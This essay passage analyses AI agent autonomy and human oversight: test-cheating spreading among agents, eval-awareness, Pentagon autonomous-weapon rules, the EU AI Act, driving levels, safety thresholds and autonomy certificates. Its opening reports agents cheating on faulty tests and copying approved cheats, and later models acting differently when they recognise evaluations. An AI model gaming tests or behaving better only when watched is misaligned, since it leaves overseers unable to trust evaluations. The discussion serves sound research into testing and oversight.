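Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This suggests agents get a working method from the record as well as a sign of approval. Agents often cited the approval as their reason, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

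Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no code was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Most of the study's 20,111 agents used one model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for other kinds of work.

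The study does give testers a reason to add what an agent can see of other agents' work to their list of conditions. Suppose the shop runs several copies of desk C with a shared log of settled complaints. A tester who starts every copy with an empty log won't find out what happens after one copy records that an unjustified refund closed a complaint quickly.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model recognises them as tests. Models often say they seem to be in an evaluation and speculate about its purpose, and they occasionally change their behaviour in response, according to Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026).

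If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in real use, because the model can recognise those tests too.

Evaluation can change a model's behaviour in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), however, reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark.

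A tester who doesn't know the direction of the effect can't correct for it. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to measure the gap between evaluations and real use directly. This requires records of real decisions similar to those in the tests, and no such records exist yet for a model that has been used only in testing.

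## Rules that depend on a level of autonomy

Some laws and company policies impose duties that depend on how autonomous a system is, so someone has to classify the system, often before there are any records of how it behaves in use. The organisation that builds or buys the system usually makes the first classification, often based on how it intends people to use the system.

### Who selects the target

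The US Department of Defense sets out its rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can override it. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected.

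A semi-autonomous weapon may still do a lot by itself, such as finding possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot. The operator may also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, and not just a model of tank.

Autonomous weapons generally need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the military puts them into use. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve. The table applies the rules to some simple cases.

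| Weapon and intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one tank and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator picks one column of tanks and the missile chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone searches a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A crewed ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, and a sailor can stop it | Autonomous | No, because supervised defence against sudden attacks is exempt |
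| A device chooses empty vehicles by itself and stops their engines with radio waves | Autonomous | No, because non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects is exempt |
| A landmine | Outside the directive | No |

The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. The approval no longer covers the weapon if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A weapon that changes through machine learning also has to go through testing again, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026).

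The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", despite a common belief that it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version added neither rule.

The service or agency proposing a weapon must submit it for review, and a working group advises on request whether a review is necessary. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who makes that decision. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. The site inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary can do when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any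 waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. This requirement wouldn't alert Congress to a weapon wrongly classified as semi-autonomous, because the service wouldn't need a waiver for it.

### Intended use or capability

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they are able to do ("can select") and semi-autonomous weapons by how their owner plans to use them ("intended to only engage"). A drone that can pick its own targets fits both definitions if its owner intends an operator to pick them. In practice the owner's intention decides, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review unless it has a mode in which its owner intends it to act autonomously.

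Porter and colleagues objected to this feature in the 2012 version. They argue that testers need to know what a system can do, and that a sensible plan for its use depends on how far people can trust it, which nobody knows before testing. The problem is worse because the first classification comes before formal development, when there is the least evidence.

Suppose a drone finds tanks in its camera image and an operator taps the one to attack. The drone is semi-autonomous. If an update later removes the operator's step, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs a senior review. But if the earlier testers tested only the intended use, they will have no record of how well the drone picks targets by itself.

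The word "select" is also unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asks whether it means anything more than "detect". The 2023 version defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, yet it also allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets. The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore depends on whether the operator really makes a choice after the machine suggests targets.

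There is still a good case for classifying weapons by use, and Porter and colleagues accept that the directive could be useful for decisions about employing them. A homing missile in flight may attack any suitable ship its seeker finds, so judged by capability alone, it selects its own target. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the ship they chose. Firing the same missile into a busy shipping lane would be much more dangerous. Classifying by capability would ignore this difference, and it would send many ordinary missiles to senior review. Even the existing definition covers mundane, decades-old platforms, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025).

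Classifying a system by its use works only as long as people keep to that use. The directive therefore requires commanders to get approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. It is probably best for testers to record everything the weapon can do and for reviewers to approve particular uses.

Porter and colleagues propose something similar for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate. They compare the process to the training of junior doctors. The system learns all its skills, but at first the military allows it to use only the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the riskier skills. If those recorded decisions are good, the military gradually allows it to use more skills with less supervision.

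The directive is harder to apply to software that serves many weapons at once. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, should itself count as a weapon system. Suppose the software proposes 200 targets in a shift and an operator accepts each one after ten seconds. Every missile would count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, but the operator would have spent only 33 minutes on all 200.

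In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the Secretary of Defense that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updated definitions to entirely new ones.

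Congress has been working on its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes legislation that would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons, but notes that the text doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. Without an explanation, a person spending ten seconds on each target might count as human judgment.

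### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on its use. A shop's refund agent would not normally be high-risk, but a system that used the same language model to rank job applicants would be, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, classifies it. The provider can decide that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons.

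Autonomy matters at the next stage, where Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy". The Act has no scale for that level, but it lists what overseers must be able to do, including understanding the system's limits, staying aware that they may rely on it too much, overriding its output and stopping it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

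For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. If each person would wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false matches and they judge independently, 9 per cent get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person copies the first, 30 per cent do.

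An employer could easily comply with Article 14 on paper without achieving its purpose. A recruiter may have the training, the authority and an override button. But with 400 ranked applications and one afternoon to read them, the recruiter will probably read only the top 20, so the system in effect rejects the other 380 by itself.

Article 14 was due to apply to recruitment and the other listed uses from August 2026, but the EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, so employers don't have to comply yet. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

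### Driving levels in California

California's rules for testing self-driving cars rely on the levels in SAE's J3016 standard. A company needs a state permit to test a vehicle on public roads if the vehicle is capable of level 3, 4 or 5. Testing a level 2 vehicle doesn't require a permit, because a human driver has to watch the road throughout. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, so a company's description of its own product can determine whether the rules apply.

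Tesla, for example, told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in letters in 2020 and 2021 that its software was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it, even though the software could steer through city streets, make turns and respond to traffic lights. The department at first accepted that the testing rules didn't apply. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates and videos of dangerous use.

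Tesla's classification was probably correct under J3016, but the level is a poor basis for deciding how much a regulator needs to know. A level 2 car may be able to do much of what a level 4 car does, and it depends far more on an attentive driver. Drivers may well pay less attention when a car seldom makes mistakes, as people do when they get used to approving an agent's commands. A permit system that starts at level 3 gathers no evidence about how attentive level 2 drivers are. The federal road-safety regulator partly filled this gap in 2021, when it began to require reports of certain crashes involving level 2 features as well as higher levels.

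### From autonomy to faster AI research

AI companies' safety policies require them to add safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability, called thresholds. Each company writes its own policy and generally also decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

Early policies treated autonomy as a danger in itself. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy put systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a class that posed "significantly higher risk". OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a risk category called "model autonomy".

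Both companies then shifted their attention to AI that speeds up AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, and introduced one for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It kept a test of autonomous work, but only as a signal that a model needed closer examination. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its "model autonomy" category with "AI self-improvement". A model would reach the "high" level if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as having a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

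An assistant can speed up research without having much autonomy. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them for programming, and an AI cuts the programming to 6 days, including the time a person spends approving each change. The project now takes 46 days, so research moves more than twice as fast even though the AI does nothing without approval. Conversely, an agent could run for a month without supervision and stay below the threshold because it produces nothing useful.

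The newer thresholds therefore measure an effect of AI that can have causes other than autonomy. This makes sense if the main worry is that AI will progress faster than people can manage. The thresholds are less useful for an agent that does serious damage while working alone on something other than AI research.

Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of thresholds that depend on whether a model can complete a task by itself. In one of their examples, an agent can earn money alone, while another needs its user only to click "approve". A pass-or-fail test would rate the first as more dangerous, although the risks are similar in practice.

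Anthropic said in its amended S-1 (November 2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold applies on either basis. Including expectations is sensible because safeguards take time to build. But outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they must rely heavily on the company's forecast. A company that forecast slower progress could delay its safeguards, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the forecast wrong.

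### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body make the final decision on an agent's level by issuing an autonomy certificate. This digital document sets the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, then runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes.

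Other developers could use the certificates to choose agents that work well together. In a team of only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. This seems right when a refund agent gains access to the whole customer list. But if the supplier of the agent's model updates it every two weeks, the developer could need 26 renewals a year. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. Somebody would then have to judge which updates are minor, just as somebody has to judge which changes to a weapon are substantial under Directive 3000.09.

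The proposed test is a bigger problem, because it doesn't measure what the certificate is supposed to guarantee. The evaluator finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, and rates the agent level 5 if it needs none. A capable refund agent could get this rating even if its developer had designed it to ask a clerk before every payment. The rating would then reflect the agent's ability, which Feng and colleagues themselves want to keep separate from autonomy.

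To certify an agent's maximum level, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent can't get around the clerk. If the agent waits for approval in all of 3,000 representative test payments, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of unapproved payments below about one in 1,000. A stronger safeguard would be a payment system that rejects any payment without a code from the clerk. An inspector could check the program for this rule, and the guarantee wouldn't depend on how the language model behaves.

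Claude Code can operate anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings, so even a sound certificate for level 4 would show very little about how closely a particular user supervises it. Developers would also have good reason to dispute a rating once customers or insurers began to rely on it, because nobody appears to have shown that independent raters agree on Feng's levels.

### Whether to forbid full autonomy

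Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their main argument is that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. An agent with more control can expose more private data, for instance, and its mistakes can build up over many steps before anyone notices. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

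Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, calls tools and decides whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set.

This ranking combines the decision space with autonomy. A coding agent that waits for approval before running each command could rank near the top because it can write any program, while a refund agent that pays customers without asking anyone would rank lower because it can't write code. Cihon and colleagues found that eight of the ten applications they inspected could run any code, so a ban might affect many ordinary products, depending on what counted as a limit. A clearer rule would apply to agents that can run any code and that nobody is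 in a position to stop.

The argument about risk is convincing for agents with many choices and access to important systems, but not for every machine. An airbag acts completely independently, and it would be useless if someone had to approve its deployment first. Feng and colleagues also think fully autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention would make the results worse. If risk rises steadily with autonomy, that justifies caution at every level, but it doesn't show that the benefits stop exactly at the highest one.

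In a February 2026 study of usage records, Anthropic advised against rules that make people approve every action, because these would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It recommended that rules focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells agents, and many customers prefer agents that seldom stop to ask. It also ran the experiment that provides some of the best evidence for its view, in which paid testers refused few of the dangerous commands. An independent group should repeat that experiment. Still, simple arithmetic supports the advice.

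Suppose a refund agent handles 500 complaints a week in ten steps each. If a clerk has to approve every step, the 5,000 approvals would take almost 42 hours at 30 seconds each, more than a normal working week. If the clerk approves only refunds above €100, and there are 100 of these a week, spending five minutes on each would take a little over eight hours. The shop could use some of the time it saves to test the clerk with planted errors.

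Anthropic's advice is therefore consistent with requiring approval for the most consequential actions. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents as long as people keep some control, and they don't call for approval of every action either. A regulator could satisfy much of both positions by requiring approval for payments above a certain size and making companies report how many planted errors their staff catch.
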